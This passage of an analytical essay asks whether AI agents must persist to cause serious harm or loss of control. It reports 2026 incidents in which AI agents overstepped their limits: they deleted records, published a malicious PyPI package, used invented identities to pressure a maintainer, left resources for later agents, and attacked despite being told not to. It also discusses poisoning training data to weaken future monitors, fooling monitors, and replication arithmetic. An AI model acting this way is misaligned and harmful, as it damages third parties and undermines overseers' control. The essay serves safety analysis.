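The steps do differ, though, in how much the total would rise if a new model made one of them certain. Making persistence certain would raise the total from 1% to 10%. Making it certain that the agent obtained computing power would raise the total only to 2.5%, and each of the two remaining steps would raise it to 2%. The hardest step therefore matters most for forecasting what better models could do, because it has the most room to become easier. The choice of defences still depends on which chance is easiest to halve, and that could be the chance of avoiding detection, however hard persistence is for the agent.

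Such a chain does not represent adaptation well. Suppose the agent can make a second, different attempt whenever a step fails, with the same chance of success as before and no penalty for the first failure. The four chances rise to 0.75, 0.19, 0.64 and 0.75, and the total rises nearly sevenfold, from 1% to about 6.8%. Defenders can reverse much of this increase by penalizing first failures, for example by stopping any agent they catch trying.

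The arithmetic also changes when there is more than one way to complete a step. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of setting up a working copy elsewhere by taking the weights and, independently, a 40% chance of doing so by copying its text files and calling a paid model. The chance that at least one route works is 52%. Halving the chance of success through the weights lowers this only to 46%, and blocking that route completely still leaves 40%. Personality self-replicators, which use the second route, therefore weaken the case that taking the weights is the decisive step. But the two routes do not produce equally dangerous copies, so a company would be wrong to protect its weights less because of this calculation.

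The most important complication is that success at different steps may have a common cause. Suppose an agent faces four barriers and gets past each one half the time on average. If the barriers are independent, it gets past all four about 6% of the time. But suppose half of all systems contain a flaw in software that every barrier relies on, and the agent has a 90% chance at each barrier with the flaw and a 10% chance without it. The average at each barrier is still 50%, but the chance of getting past all four is now about 33%. Halving the agent's chances at any one barrier would reduce this to 16%, while removing the flaw everywhere would reduce it to 0.01%, so in this example the shared flaw is more worth finding than any single step.

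OpenAI has acknowledged this kind of dependence in its policies. In 2023 it noted that its risk categories were not necessarily independent and were likely to interact. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warned about models that could both hack well and act alone for long periods. If such models bypassed sandboxing or monitoring, they could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and redesigned its network controls so that one compromise would not be enough to reach the internet. Those changes make the barriers more independent, which can matter more than strengthening any one of them.

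### What developers have chosen to track

AI companies publish policies that set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. How these policies treat autonomous replication has changed a good deal, mostly in one direction.

OpenAI's first framework, dated 18 December 2023, included persistence in its threshold for Critical, the highest risk level. The framework tracked four categories of risk, including "model autonomy", in which a model would reach Critical if it could survive and replicate, self-exfiltrate, or carry out AI research entirely by itself. One reason OpenAI gave was that such a model might adapt to people's attempts to shut it down. Its rules allowed further development only of models that scored High or below after safeguards.

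On 15 April 2025 OpenAI split this category. AI self-improvement remained a Tracked Category, which means the company measures it for each major release and prepares safeguards in advance. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a Research Category, which the company studies but does not use to hold back a release. The stated reason was that the threat models for replication were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive. The new definition of replication and adaptation begins with the ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown", so persistence is more prominent in the wording than before, although the category has less influence on releases.

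OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without advanced AI. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A robust rogue population would seem to meet this last criterion almost by definition. But OpenAI also defines replication as a danger only where it results in severe harm without the use of any capability from the Tracked Categories, such as hacking. This is an odd test for one step in a chain, because a step can be worth tracking even if it does no harm by itself.

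*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, criticizes the change directly. It rejects defending only against dangers that a company can lay out in detail, and calls that approach "doomed", especially for autonomy. The objection has since gained force because the threat is harder to call immature. By May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had shown models copying themselves between machines in a test network, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

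In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also lists arguments that could support a release, including the claim that a model cannot cause harm because it lacks "mechanisms to persist sufficiently to execute the harm". A company that relies on this claim needs to test persistence carefully, whichever category persistence belongs to.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It has three tiers for loss of control, based on how autonomous and deceptive a model is. A model that reliably evades detection is in the second tier. The examples for the third include gaining resources and expanding "against active countermeasures", which comes close to robustness. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. In August 2026 the company said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.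 It was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

Anthropic has gone further in reducing the role of autonomous replication. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of 19 September 2023, made this capability a trigger for its third AI Safety Level, a package of stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, version 2.0, of October 2024, reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped it from the thresholds. Anthropic justifies version 3.0 by pointing to competition, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on. That explains why the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, but it is not an argument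 that replication matters less.

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research and one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The last covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access and a moderate capacity for subterfuge. Anthropic is concerned that their sabotage could "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later catastrophe, for instance by manipulating how their successors are trained. This threshold concerns lasting damage, which a system could cause even if it were switched off on schedule the next day.

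These changes are weak evidence about which step is decisive. A company may stop using a threshold because the capability is hard to measure, or because delaying releases is expensive. The policies do show a shift of attention from agents that escape to agents that do damage without escaping.

### The warning levels of the Institute for Security and Technology

IST instead grades what has already happened. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It uses seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation), and drift in a model's behaviour. It also defines five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

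| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
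| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, and harm at scale with few options for containment |

Persistence has no indicator of its own. The closest is self-preserving behaviour, which includes avoiding shutdown or replacement. Persistence also appears under resource acquisition, where Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention taking data out "to establish persistent capabilities", and under scheming, which can include preserving objectives across updates. Everything up to Level 4 could happen with agents that do not survive a restart. Something like persistence becomes part of the definition only at Level 5, because corrective measures no longer work at that level.

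The warning levels depend on how widespread the observed behaviour is, so they suit a danger that builds up in public view, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually. The levels are less suited to a single robust rogue deployment that stays hidden, because they would not change until somebody found it.

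## The view that serious harm needs no persistence

An AI agent can do lasting damage in a single run, even if it never runs again. If the damage is serious enough, an operator who reliably ends every breakout at the next restart has still acted too late.

### The agent and its effects

Anthropic has described four incidents from 2026 in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The incidents comprised seven runs, and in each run one agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the similarly named fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the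 public repository most people use to install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, according to IST. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

None of these agents had to survive a restart to do this, and stopping them did not bring back the deleted records. An agent's effects can therefore outlast the agent, and they last for different reasons. Deleted records are gone for good only if nobody has a backup. The owner of stolen data can never be sure who has a copy, even if the operators destroy the container that held the only stolen copy. A corrupted dataset or a program with a planted flaw stays in use because its users don't know about the problem. It may do most of its harm after the agent has gone, as more people install the program or train models on the data.

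It can be hard to tell whether the agent persists or only its effects do. A flaw the agent plants counts as persistence of the agent if it lets the agent, or a later run, back into the system, because the flaw is then also a form of access. If the flaw only makes a payment system miscalculate, just the effect persists. Investigators who find a flaw may not know which kind it is until they work out who could have used it.

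This kind of harm does not require most of the steps in the chain described in the previous section. The agent does not need to copy its weights, earn income or acquire its own hardware, because its operator is already paying for the run.

### SQL Slammer

The best historical evidence that speed can replace persistence is SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, a computer worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself). It appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software for which a patch already existed. Slammer had no host persistence. It ran only in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it, although an unpatched machine could be reinfected once it was back online.

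*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak from network traffic. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and infected at least 75,000. It was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. After about three minutes, the worm was probing more than 55 million addresses a second.

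At first, each copy infected about seven new machines a minute. To stop the growth with restarts alone, operators would have had to restart each machine within an average of about nine seconds of infection. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. Moore and colleagues found that this relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could.

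Slammer had no destructive payload, but its traffic alone caused network outages, cancelled flights and cash machine failures, and interfered with elections. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) quoted Nicholas Weaver, one of the analysts, as saying that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. That version would have done lasting damage in ten minutes, even though restarting a machine would still have removed the worm.

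The real worm shows only that a program can reach a huge number of machines without host persistence. Most of the disruption ended once people had blocked the traffic and patched their servers. Moore and colleagues also imagined a worm that stopped probing after ten minutes and lay dormant on 75,000 machines, to do harm later. They thought it would take hours or days to identify such an attack, and that many of the machines might never be found. A worm that existed only in memory could not have stayed dormant for long, because ordinary restarts would have gradually removed its copies. Speed can therefore replace persistence for immediate damage, but it is a poor substitute if the attacker wants to choose when to do the damage.

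AI agents are also far slower than the Slammer worm, which needed only one flaw that was identical on every target. The agents in Anthropic's incidents took hours to get into a few systems. But an agent only has to be faster than the people who might stop it. An attack that takes thirty hours could be over before an organisation that reviews its logs once a week notices it.

### The AI Security Institute's testing incident

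In late July 2026, agents tried to cause this kind of harm during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says they took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute had tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, with 122 runs in total. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so no agent had to break out of its sandbox. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

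In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It invented identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. A member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer, who rejected the code. A timeline from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), covers 34.5 hours of this run.

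The activity as a whole lasted from 25 to 28 July. It ended after AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days. The team caught them through general network monitoring that was not designed to watch the test.

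Some things did remain after individual runs ended. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. This part of the incident involved persistence, since access outlasted the run that created it. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, but it could not recall everything. According to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, an analysis by a software security company, the agent had also sent five file transfers, two of them with malicious contents, and AISI could not establish whether the recipients had opened them.

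In August, AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and in October, AISI (2026) wrote more firmly that there had been none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5's actions "impacted real people and organizations". The two descriptions are compatible because strangers had to deal with the agent's messages and code, even though the agent did them no lasting damage.

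The incident is evidence that agents will attempt harm that outlasts them, and weaker evidence that they can achieve it. The agent needed only one approval, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the attempt was not due to chance. The researchers restarted the model from the point just before it submitted the malicious code, with simulated responses and no internet connection. They edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 such edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations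 where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5, but the researchers think its restraint may partly reflect a suspicion that it was being evaluated.

When the harm is done before a run ends, defenders have to limit what the agent can reach or stop it while it works. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch behaviour like that in its own incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after July. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring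 before resuming most of its evaluations.

### Damage while people remain in control

One reply to this view is that an AI system can do grave harm while people still control it. AISI could end every run within an hour of the alert. A company that has lost its customer records can still switch off the agent that deleted them. As noted in the first section, IST rated these incidents at Level 2. Even a much worse attack on a hospital would not by itself make an AI system impossible to stop.

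This seems right, within limits. Slammer and the incidents of 2026 count against the claim that serious harm requires persistence, but not against the claim that loss of control does. The distinction matters little to the hospital, and a government might reasonably spend more on preventing sudden damage than on preventing a loss of control it considers unlikely.

Repetition does not change the answer much either. If thousands of short runs each did some harm and then ended, the total harm could be enormous, but the developer could stop it by starting no more runs. People would lose control only if they could no longer do that, or if they kept starting runs because they had come to rely on the agents or did not know where the harm was coming from.

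### Changing the next model, or its oversight

The reply fails when a single act changes the next model or how people oversee it. For example, an agent that helps prepare training data at an AI company could spend an hour altering some of the data so that the next model tends to overlook certain kinds of misconduct by other AI systems. The agent's session would end on schedule. The company would then train the new model on the altered data, make it a monitor and give other agents more freedom because the monitor reported so few problems. By then the first agent would not have existed for months, but its change would still have an effect because the company was paying to run the monitor.

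This would undermine human control indirectly, because the agent would weaken people's ability to keep control without taking it itself. It is no longer far-fetched that an agent would have the access to do this. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter commentary, points out that agents with broad permissions already work on the research and infrastructure behind the next generation of models. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, described in the previous section, covers this kind of sabotage.

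Assessments of persistence can miss this danger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment and how robust they could make it. It found that such deployments could plausibly start but would not be highly robust. This is reassuring about harms that take a long time, but much less so about an act that takes an hour, because a small, short-lived deployment may be enough. An authorised agent that tampers with its assigned work would not need a rogue deployment.

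A short deployment is also harder to catch. In the earlier example, a company had a 5% chance each week of finding a hidden deployment, which gives it about a 0.03% chance of finding one that lasts an hour. The altered data or planted flaw must then stay hidden, and it may face the same 5% weekly risk of being found. But unlike a group of agents, it uses no computing power and sends no messages while it waits.

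80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) relays the view of the specialist who spent three weeks inside Anthropic that a rogue agent might plant small weaknesses before the company caught it, but that staff would find and reverse most of them afterwards. The chance that staff would miss at least one depends on how many there are and how likely each is to be found. If an agent plants 20 flaws and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 88%. If they have a 99% chance, it falls to 18%. A real investigation would probably do better than the first figure suggests, because investigators who find one flaw can use it to look for others. A surviving flaw would also have to be significant to cause serious harm.

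The agent's more basic difficulty is that it has to predict what a small change to the data will do to a model that does not exist yet, and it will not be around to see the result or correct a mistake. The company may filter the data again, change its training methods or notice the new model's odd behaviour in tests. Persistence would help, since agents that were still present could adjust their tampering from one model to the next. But pre-release tests are not a dependable safeguard. Anthropic admits that its own tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed in the PyPI incident, even though nobody had tried to hide it.

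Loss of control therefore still requires something to last, but it need not be the agent, and people may maintain it without knowing. After an incident, a company has to confirm that the agent is gone and also find out what the agent could have changed, above all in training data, scoring programs and monitors. If it cannot rule out tampering, the safe course is to return to copies from before the agent had access and discard any model trained since. That could mean throwing away months of expensive work on a suspicion, and the longer a change goes unnoticed, the more work the company would have to discard.

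## Can a restart or clean-up end an infection? The record from malware

Long before AI agents existed, security teams had to work out whether an intruder was gone, and some large malware outbreaks left good records of which remedies worked. The best-known cases range from Mirai, which any restart removed, to the 2023 attack on Barracuda's mail appliances, after which the company told customers to replace them.

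What it takes to remove malware depends on where it is stored. A program that exists only in a machine's working memory disappears when the machine restarts. One stored on disk can start again after each restart until somebody deletes it or reinstalls the system from a clean copy. Firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's hardware, can stay infected even after a reinstall, so the owner may have to reload the maker's version or buy a new device. An attacker who still has a working account can get back in after any of these remedies.

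### Mirai

Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected home routers, network cameras and video recorders, at first by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Its operators used the infected devices as a botnet, a group of machines under common control, to flood websites with traffic. According to *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, it reached 64,500 devices in 20 hours and held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 that September. It briefly peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a variant began infecting routers by a new method.

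Mirai did all this without host persistence. It deleted its own program file to hide, which left it running only in memory. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) infected seven devices in a laboratory and found that a restart stopped the malware on all of them. They then reconnected each device to the internet three times. Mirai reinfected six of the devices, after average times ranging from under two minutes to 47 minutes. The seventh, a camera, avoided reinfection only because it blocked all logins for half an hour after each wrong password.

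The average across those six devices was about 21 minutes. At that rate, a device restarted once a day would still be infected more than 98% of the time. The American cybersecurity agency CISA, in *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*, advised owners to disconnect the device, restart it, change the password and only then reconnect it, because Mirai was likely to return quickly if the device was reconnected with its old password.

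In people's homes, however, the infection returned much less often. Çetin and colleagues worked with a European internet provider that cut some infected customers off from most of the internet until they dealt with the problem. After 14 days, 92% of these customers were clean, compared with 77% of those who only got an email and 74% of those who got no warning. The last figure is probably high largely because people switch devices off for their own reasons. Only 58% of the provider's business customers, who also got no warning and may restart their equipment less often, were clean.

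Of 97 customers whom the provider had cut off in an earlier part of the study, only five had another infection in the following five months. Many of the customers had misunderstood the problem and had, for example, run antivirus software on a computer when another device was infected. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations for the low figure and found none satisfactory. Something besides the restart must have changed in most of these homes, so the laboratory result shows how quickly a device can be reinfected but is a poor guide to how often that happened.

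Experts also disagree about why the botnet shrank to about 100,000 devices by February 2017. The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017) quotes Ken Munro, a security consultant, who thought Mirai botnets were small mainly because the infection did not survive a restart. But the infection did not survive restarts when the botnet peaked at 600,000 devices either. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated in certain networks. The number of infected devices at one Colombian provider fell by 98.5%, which suggests that some operators took action. Both explanations could be right if operators made reinfection harder and ordinary restarts then removed the remaining copies.

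Mirai's code outlasted the original botnet. Somebody published the source code on 30 September 2016, and Antonakakis and colleagues later counted 33 separate clusters of control servers, which suggests several competing operators. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, Mirai-based attacks were still the third most common type of network-layer flooding attack in the first quarter of 2025. Restarts and arrests could not have prevented this, because anyone with the published code could start a new botnet.

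### The epidemic threshold

Mirai had population persistence without host persistence. Epidemiologists can work out when this is possible using a standard model of infections that victims can catch again as soon as they recover. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the model to computer viruses in 1991.

Let β be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day while almost every machine is still uninfected. Let δ be the daily removal rate, so that a copy lasts 1/δ days on average. If *i* is the infected share of the machines, it changes at the rate

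d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*) − δ*i*.

The first term on the right is the rate of new infections. It includes the factor (1 − *i*) because some attempts reach machines that are already infected. The second term is the rate of removals. When very few machines are infected, (1 − *i*) is close to 1, so the infection grows if β is greater than δ and shrinks if β is less than δ. The ratio R = β/δ is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before somebody removes it, and the threshold for growth is R = 1.

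Suppose each copy makes 0.4 new copies a day and owners clean an infected machine after two days on average. Then δ is 0.5 and R is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The infection dies out, but a population of 1,000 copies would take about ten weeks to fall to one.

If the average clean-up takes four days, δ is 0.25 and R is 1.6. The infection now grows until new infections and removals balance, at *i* = 1 − 1/R = 37.5% of machines. It then stays at that level, even though the average copy lasts only four days.

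Near the threshold, therefore, the speed of clean-up can decide whether the infection survives. Defenders can also reduce the number of machines open to infection. If they permanently protect a share *p* of the machines, R falls to R(1 − *p*). With R at 1.6, they have to protect just over 37.5% of the machines to end the infection, even if clean-up takes four days. Changing a device's password gives it this protection, while a restart alone only removes the current copy.

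Early in its spread, Mirai doubled about every 75 minutes. To stop that growth with restarts alone, owners would have had to restart each device within an average of about 108 minutes of infection, and few owners of a network camera would know within two hours that anything was wrong. Against SQL Slammer, defenders would have had only seconds.

The model makes several strong assumptions. It treats all machines as equally vulnerable and equally likely to contact one another. In real networks a few machines have far more contacts than most, and an infection can last among those few even when R, calculated from averages, is below 1. The model also keeps both rates constant, although defenders usually speed up once they notice an outbreak, and it assumes that a cleaned machine is immediately vulnerable again. That assumption evidently did not hold for most of the homes in the Dutch and Japanese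 researchers' study.

Chance also matters when there are only a few copies. In the random version of the model, a single copy with R at 1.6 has a 62.5% chance of dying out along with all its descendants, because somebody may remove it before it has made any copies. Ten copies have about a 0.9% chance of dying out early. Removing the first few copies is therefore much more effective than removing the same number from an established population.

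Finally, the model assumes that people clean machines one at a time. If all the infected machines restarted at the same moment, an infection that existed only in memory would end whatever the value of R, unless its operators started it again from their own server. Owners of hundreds of thousands of cameras in many countries cannot coordinate this, but a company that owns all the affected machines might be able to.

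### VPNFilter

On 23 May 2018, American authorities and Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's security research arm, disclosed that malware called VPNFilter had infected home and office routers and storage devices. Shadowserver's *VPNFilter* (2018) gives Talos's count of more than 500,000 infections in 54 countries. Unlike Mirai, VPNFilter had host persistence, but only for a small starter program, which survived a restart. Cisco Talos considered this unusual for malware on such devices. The starter program's main purpose was to fetch a larger program that could steal information or disable the device, but a restart removed that larger program.

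The FBI's *Foreign Cyber Actors Target Home and Office Routers and Networked Devices Worldwide* advised the public to restart the routers "to temporarily disrupt the malware". After a restart, the starter program would try to fetch the larger program again. The Justice Department had obtained court orders that let the FBI seize an internet domain the starter program used for this, so a restarted device would contact an FBI server, which recorded its address. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, passed the addresses to internet providers and national response teams that could help the owners.

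The restart was thus useful mainly for finding infected devices. US-CERT's *Cyber Actors Target Home and Office Routers and Networked Devices Worldwide* gave network professionals stricter instructions, telling them to remove the starter program and block its connections before restarting anything, so that the larger program could not come back.

Many devices stayed infected anyway. The number of addresses contacting the seized domain peaked at 14,966 on 24 July 2018, according to Shadowserver's *Special Reports* (2022). Trend Micro, a security company, and Shadowserver counted 5,447 in January 2021, and some remained in February 2022. These figures cannot be compared with Talos's 500,000, because they include only devices that contacted that one domain. Many people had routers from their internet provider and could not update the firmware themselves. Trend Micro expected the remaining infections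 to last for years, perhaps until somebody replaced the devices.

Trend Micro tested the 5,447 networks with these leftovers and found from their responses that anyone who understood the malware could have taken over 363 of them. The original operators had meanwhile switched to a replacement, Cyclops Blink, which was active by June 2019, about 13 months after the disclosure, and persisted in the firmware of the devices it infected. Shadowserver reported 1,573 addresses that were probably infected on 23 February 2022. That March, the Justice Department removed the malware from the devices that controlled the botnet, which cut the operators off from thousands of other infected devices. Owners still had to secure their own devices, and on 21 April Shadowserver listed 511 addresses as probably still infected.

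### Conficker and Emotet

Defenders can also leave infected machines as they are and cut the connection to whoever controls them. The largest such attempt was against Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Conficker spread to millions of machines and interfered with the usual remedies by disabling Windows updates and popular antivirus products and blocking access to security websites.

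Each computer infected with Conficker used a formula to generate 250 internet domains a day, which it checked for new instructions. The attackers needed to register only one of these domains to reach their botnet, while defenders had to block them all. Companies, researchers and domain registries formed the Conficker Working Group to block them. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with members, describes how the attackers responded. In February 2009 they released a version that raised the number of domains to 50,000 a day from April, and they installed it on nearly a million computers despite the blocks. The group took under three weeks to organise the blocking of the larger number of domains, and it kept most of the botnet out of the attackers' reach.

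The members considered this their biggest success, and their inability to clean the infected machines their biggest failure. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tracked the machines through the domains that defenders had seized. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected, even though the botnet's creators had long since abandoned it. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had made no visible difference. Clean-up seemed to be even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP.

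In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by about 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 15 years to fall to a thousand. The decline may have been slow partly because the blocks worked so well. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers didn't spend money on cleanup because they saw little danger in a botnet without a controller. They also found other malware on some of the same machines, so neglecting the cleanup still did harm.

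Conficker and Mirai suggest that host persistence doesn't decide how dangerous malware is. Conficker remained on machines for years after its creators had lost the ability to give those machines orders and so could not use it. Any restart removed Mirai, but its operators could still give orders to the machines it infected. Within two months it grew into a botnet that could hit a journalist's website with more than 600 gigabits of traffic a second, among the largest attacks on record at the time.

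Emotet shows that an operation can return even after defenders have cut its connection to infected machines and cleaned them. It began in 2014 as software for stealing bank details, and its operators later used it to deliver other criminals' malware. American prosecutors counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. In January 2021, police from eight countries, coordinated by Europol, took over its control servers and used them to send infected machines a file that removed Emotet on 25 April. Unlike the Conficker Working Group, the police had the access to remove the malware themselves, without persuading each owner to act.

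By mid-November 2021, Emotet was back, and another botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version of it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. The police had dealt with Emotet's servers and the infected machines, but some people still had the code and a partner could supply new victims. Emotet was rebuilt from these resources, so further work on the cleaned machines could not have prevented its return.

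### The Barracuda mail appliances

Barracuda Networks sells appliances that filter companies' email. In May 2023 it discovered that intruders had been exploiting a previously unknown flaw in them since at least October 2022. It sent a patch to all the appliances on 20 May, within days of the first warning. The patch fixed the flaw but did not remove intruders who were already inside some of the devices. On 6 June the company told affected customers to replace their appliances, regardless of which patches they had installed. It said about 5% of active appliances showed signs of compromise.

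Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Barracuda, blamed a group it linked to China. Within days of the patch, the group had altered its malware and added more ways to stay on selected devices. Mandiant later reported that, on a small share of the compromised appliances, the intruders had also prepared for the device to be replaced. An owner who restored saved settings from one of these appliances to a new device could have infected the new one.

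Replacing hardware is about as thorough as a remedy for one machine can be, but its success still depended on what the owner connected or copied afterwards. Although Barracuda could fix the flaw remotely, it evidently could not assure affected customers that a patched appliance was clean, so they had to discard hardware that might have been repairable. Replacing machines on a schedule, before anyone suspects them, avoids having to judge whether a patched machine is clean.

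### How far the comparison carries to AI

The most obvious difference between a worm and an AI model is size. When Air and colleagues had models copy themselves between test machines, the larger open-weight model had about 119 gigabytes of weights, more than 300 million times the size of SQL Slammer. Only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have the graphics chips and memory to run a copy. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers that are also vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

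Whether copies spread faster than they are removed depends heavily on this bottleneck. Each copy in the experiment took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. If a copy could find a new host every hour and lasted ten days, it would make 240 more before anyone removed it. But if it found a suitable server only once every 20 days, R would be 0.5, below the epidemic threshold of 1, and the population would die out however quickly it transferred its files. We therefore can't infer much about population persistence from copying time until somebody measures how often an agent can find a host.

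An AI copy is also easier to notice than Mirai was. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of graphics chips and network scanning among the signs that defenders could look for. Owners also have more reason to look. An infected camera still works as a camera, but a server that could run one of the smaller models in the experiment rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and a company paying for one is likely to notice if something else is using it. But AI companies, which have the most suitable hardware, routinely move huge files and run models, so the signs may be least useful there.

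An AI system might have an advantage over ordinary malware because it can change its approach after defenders remove some of its copies. Ordinary malware does the same thing everywhere until its developers release a new version, so defenders who have found one remedy can apply it to every copy. Conficker's developers took weeks to respond to the blocks, and VPNFilter's took about a year to release a successor. Air and colleagues expect autonomous AI to add adaptive evasion and persistence during defenders' response to what a worm can do. The agents in their experiment chose different ways to transfer the weights and set up each copy differently, which would make it harder to find all the copies by searching for one pattern.

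In the model, adaptation means that the rates change. Suppose defenders have reduced the average clean-up time to two days, so that R is 0.8 and the population is shrinking. If the agents then change their behaviour enough that clean-up takes four days again, R returns to 1.6 and the population grows. However, nobody in the experiment was trying to remove the copies, and each target had a single, fairly easy vulnerability and none of the usual defensive layers. The experiment is therefore evidence that agents can vary what they do, but not that they can keep evading people who are trying to remove them.

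The remedy that worked best against Conficker, cutting infected machines off from their controller, would be less effective against an AI copy that runs its own weights. A botnet without its controller mostly waits, but such a copy can decide what to do next. Air and colleagues point out that it needs nothing from outside once the transfer is complete, so defenders would have to disable every copy. The personality self-replicators described earlier would be easier to stop this way, because they depend on a model provider much as Conficker's machines depended on their controller.

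The comparison with malware is weakest for a rogue deployment inside an AI company. One owner has all the machines and can in principle stop them at the same time, so it does not have to clean them faster than the AI copies itself. In the malware cases, most of the infected machines belonged to people who did not know about the infection, could not fix it or had little reason to try.

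## Does disposable infrastructure take persistence away?

An organisation that owns all its machines can replace them on a schedule, whether or not it suspects an intruder. Many companies already do this through immutable infrastructure, ephemeral infrastructure or both. When a machine is replaced, an intruder loses whatever it stored there, but it may already have finished its work on that machine or stored something elsewhere.

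### Where the practice came from

Security researchers wanted services that could keep running safely after a break-in. In *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)* (2009), Bangalore and Sood tested a web server that ran on a rotating set of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. Each one faced the internet for less than a minute before a fresh one took over, with little effect on response times. According to *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), most earlier intrusion-tolerant designs also restore their machines at fixed intervals.

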